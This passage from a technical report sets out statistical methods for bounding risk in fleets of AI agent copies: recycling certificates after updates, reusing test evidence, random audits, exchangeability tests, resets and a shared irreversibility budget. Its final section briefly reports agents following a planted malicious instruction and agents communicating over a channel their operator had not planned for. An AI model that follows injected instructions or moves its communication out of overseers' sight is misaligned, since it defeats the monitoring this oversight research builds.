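If an update affects only part of an agent's behaviour, an earlier proof may still cover the rest. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) gives a method for recovering a guarantee when the analyst knows which states the change affects but not what happens in them.

The method starts with a certificate that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. Like a barrier certificate, this certificate assigns a score to every state. The score is at most 1 at the start, at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches the target or the score reaches 1/(1 − ρ). By Ville's inequality, described earlier, the score reaches a level L with probability at most 1/L, so the system enters an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − ρ.

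Now suppose the behaviour changes in some region where the score is never below m. The system enters that region with probability at most 1/m. Lutz and colleagues treat every visit as a possible failure, which gives a new guarantee of

min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

If m is below 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing. Otherwise, the bound is provably the best guarantee it can give without information about the new behaviour.

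In their example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a certified success probability of 0.88. When conditions change in a third room, the guarantee falls to 0.70, even though the robot normally has no reason to go there. For a longer journey through several rooms, the original route's guarantee falls to zero, but the method finds another route with a guarantee of at least 0.33.

Training a new certificate from scratch took an average of 919 seconds in the experiments, and *VeRecycle* was about a thousand times faster. In the tests on longer journeys, its average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for new certificates. Refining the old certificates, a slower process, gave 0.42. The gap between *VeRecycle* and refinement was largest when the change was next to the destination, where *VeRecycle* averaged 0.24 and refinement averaged 0.40.

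These guarantees are far too weak for a fleet of 100 agents, but the same reasoning works with smaller risks. The barrier certificate described earlier gives a degraded agent a score of 0.02 and limits the expected score after 50 tasks to 0.001. The probability that an agent becomes degraded during those tasks is therefore at most 0.001/0.02, or 5%. If an update changes what degraded agents do in an unknown way, the limit on each agent's risk rises from 0.1% to 5%, and the union bound for the fleet rises to 500%, which is useless. A change confined to a state that agents reach once in 10,000 months would add at most 0.01 percentage points to each agent's risk and 1 percentage point to the fleet's.

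The premise is plausible when the change is a new tool that the agent can call only in certain states. But retraining the weights can change the agent's behaviour in any state, so no region is certain to be unaffected.

### Carrying test evidence across an update

Test results for an old version are evidence about a new one only if the analyst can say how the two are related. Conservative Bayesian inference can use a belief that the update did no harm, but the result depends on the exact form of that belief.

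*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) compares two versions of the belief. In the weaker version, the analyst believes with probability φ that the new system's risk is no higher than the old one's. More evidence that the old system is safe can then reduce confidence in the new one. In one example, confidence in the new system rises until the old one has handled about 5 × 10⁸ demands without failure, then falls.

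The fall occurs because the weaker belief does not specify when the update is harmful. The least favourable prior puts the harmful cases where the old system was extremely safe, so those cases become more probable as evidence of that safety accumulates.

The stronger belief, unconditional improvement, is that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true risk was. With an unlimited failure-free record for the old version, the worst-case confidence in the new one follows the earlier conservative formula, with φ in place of the analyst's initial belief θ. Suppose the analyst has 50% initial confidence that the new version's risk is at most 0.0001 and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. This takes 3,270 failure-free runs without the old record, but 830 with it if φ = 90%. With no new runs, confidence is exactly φ, so the old version's record cannot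 remove doubts about the update.

The assumption of unconditional improvement is reasonable if the update adds an independent monitor that can only block actions, because the new system then fails only where the old one would have failed. It is not reasonable for an update meant to make the agent more capable, or for changes the agent makes as it learns. Changes of the latter kind reduced safety in the memory experiments described earlier.

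Even with a plausible belief, old evidence may replace little new testing. In the example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, φ is also 0.9 but the belief takes the weaker form, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one. The study keeps the vehicle's software the same and leaves software updates to future work.

Fixing a fault is also an update. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that, after a fix, it is more conservative to keep the whole test record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the tests. Restarting seems cautious because it discards the earlier successes, but it also discards the failure. In the classical calculation, if an agent fails on run 500, a limit of 0.001 requires about 4,240 more successful runs when the failure stays in the record, compared with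 2,995 after a restart. The difference shrinks if the failure comes later, and if it comes late enough, restarting requires more runs.

An operator can also test whether the updates did harm. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly modify themselves and reuse the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Adding up a lower confidence limit for each accepted change gives a bound on their overall progress, but it subtracts a margin for sampling error every time, so ten changes with a margin of 0.01 each lose 0.1 in total. Comparing the current agent directly with the original subtracts only one margin, although that margin must be larger to allow for the many sequences of changes the agent could have accepted. Even a margin of 0.01 is ten times the 0.001 risk in the example fleet, so ruling out harm as small as that risk would take a much larger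 test.

After an update, an operator can limit the damage from a wrong assumption by enlarging the fleet in stages again. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this approach for new types of system.

### Auditing copies at random

Random sampling gives information about a whole fleet even if its agents differ. Suppose the operator picks copies at random from a very large fleet and inspects each for faults. If at least 5% of the fleet is faulty, the probability that 59 randomly chosen copies are all sound is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An audit of 59 copies that finds no fault therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 5% are faulty. In a fleet of exactly 100, auditing 45 different copies is enough, because each inspection leaves fewer unchecked copies that could be faulty.

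The claim holds only if the audit detects every fault. If it detects only half of them, the large fleet needs an audit of 119 copies. A few test runs can miss a harmful memory, since a copy with a monthly risk of 0.05 has to be tested for 59 simulated months to have a 95% chance of being detected. With 95% detection, the audit needs 62 copies and a total of 3,658 simulated months.

An audit that finds no fault limits only the number of faulty copies. In the fleet of 100, up to four could still be faulty, and if nothing limits their risk, at least one failure may be certain. The audit can still help bound the risk of harms that require many failures. Suppose each sound copy has at most a 0.0005 chance of failing in a month. If ten copies fail in a month, at least six of them must be sound, even if all four faulty copies fail. The expected number of failures among the 96 sound copies is at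 most 0.048 a month, so the probability of six or more is at most 0.048/6, or 0.8%, however the failures depend on one another.

Random audits are poor at finding a single bad copy. Auditing 45 of 100 copies gives a 45% chance of finding it, and raising that chance to 95% requires auditing 95 copies.

An operator who needs to limit only the average risk can do so with no more runs than testing one copy takes. For each run, the operator picks a copy at random, duplicates it with its current memory and tools, and gives the duplicate a randomly chosen month of work. The probability that such a run fails is the average risk of all the copies. As before, 2,995 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 0.001 on that average with 95% confidence, and the union bound for the fleet is 10%. The method remains valid even if the agents differ in unknown ways, but the result does not identify the dangerous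 agents and becomes outdated as the copies continue to change. It also leaves out risks that arise only when the agents interact.

### Testing whether copies are exchangeable

An operator might also look for signs that the copies are no longer exchangeable. Modern sequential tests do this with bets like those in the continuous-monitoring certificates, but here the bets are fair if the outcomes are exchangeable. A score of 20 is strong evidence that the outcomes are not exchangeable.

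*Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) cites a proof that a bettor who sees outcomes one at a time cannot profit from any game that is fair under every exchangeable distribution. One solution, from *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), is to take outcomes in pairs. If a pair contains one success and one failure, exchangeability makes either order equally likely, so the bettor can bet on the order.

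The same idea can compare two copies. Suppose an operator gives each task to both a fresh copy and a copy that has worked for months. If the copies are exchangeable and exactly one fails, each is equally likely to be the one that failed. The operator multiplies the score by 1.2 if the older copy failed and by 0.8 if the fresh one did. If the older copy is 1.5 times as likely to fail, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 tasks on which exactly one copy fails. If the copies fail independently, with risks of 0.001 and 0.0015 per task, this takes about 60,000 tasks in total, because both copies succeed on almost every task.

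No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) gives the example of a sequence in which the first outcome has probability 0.1 and all later ones 0.2. Only one outcome differs from the rest, which is too little evidence for any test. A test's power also depends on the kind of departure it targets. The paper's main method tests whether each outcome depends on the previous one, while other methods test for a sudden change.

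These tests cannot detect dangerous changes that leave the copies exchangeable, such as a shared flaw or the randomly stored memories described earlier. Comparing two copies also gives little information about the other 98. A low score is not evidence that a symmetric model is right, though a high score is a good reason to stop relying on one.

### Freezing and resetting copies

An operator can prevent most divergence by freezing the agents' weights, memory and tools at launch. The original template then remains valid until the agents' surroundings change. However, the agents cannot learn from their work, so they can keep repeating a mistake that a customer has already corrected.

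Resetting is less strict. The agents may learn, but the operator regularly restores every copy to the same saved version. In the earlier example, where each copy has a 1% chance a month of storing a harmful memory, the monthly probability of at least one failure rises from 4.9% to 46% after a year without resets. If the operator resets every copy at the end of each month, it stays at 4.9%.

Resetting the agents works only if it removes everything that has changed. If agents have written harmful lessons to a shared database, restored copies can read them again. The interval between resets also has to be shorter than the time the copies take to diverge. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took up different roles within hours, so a monthly reset would have come too late.

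Neither method makes failures independent. Frozen copies all keep the same hidden flaw, and a copy that learns to avoid it cannot pass on the lesson. An operator can recover some of the benefit of learning by collecting lessons from the copies, testing them centrally and releasing the useful ones to every agent at once. The copies stay identical, but each release changes them and needs its own safety evidence, and a harmful lesson that passes the tests reaches the whole fleet.

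### A shared budget for the fleet

A risk budget limits the total harm that agents can do, without assuming that they are alike or fail independently. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a trusted program that stands between the agents and the outside world. Before an agent takes an action that it cannot fully undo, the program estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair, and adds it to a running total for all the agents. If this would take the total over its limit, the program blocks the action or refers it to a person.

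In the simulation, agents buy supplies for a company. Each order must be below $50,000, and the company tolerates a total exposure of $250,000. When a price alert makes every agent want to buy at once, their orders can total far more than $250,000, even though each is within its own limit. The table gives the average exposure as a multiple of $250,000.

| Agents | Separate limits only | Shared budget |
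|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.48 |

In 300 simulated runs with 50 agents, separate limits led to excessive exposure every time, while the shared budget never did. Unlike most of the fleet bounds above, the budget does not weaken as the fleet grows. A similar shared budget could keep the server in the earlier example below 500 requests a minute, however many agents use it.

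The budget blocks useful work as well as harmful work. In the simulation, it allowed all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered. Once the agents had used up the budget, later routine orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but exposure then exceeded the company's tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

The guarantee also depends on correct prices. Exposure was excessive in 32% of runs when the program charged half the correct amount, and in 77% when attackers passed off final payments as refundable. Dependence between agents can also make the prices wrong. The program normally assumed that the company could recover most of each purchase. When the shared price alert also cut the average share recovered from 75% to 25%, exposure was excessive in 59% of runs, even though the account still appeared to be within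 its limit.

Such shared causes are common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public test records in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted malicious instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same external action in response.

The program also can't count an action against the budget unless the action passes through it. The agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through a channel that their operator had not planned for, and a program that did not cover that channel would have recorded none of that communication. Some harms are also unsuited to a budget. If a single leak of a secret key is unacceptable, no positive budget for leaks is small enough, and the program has to block every action that could reveal the key.
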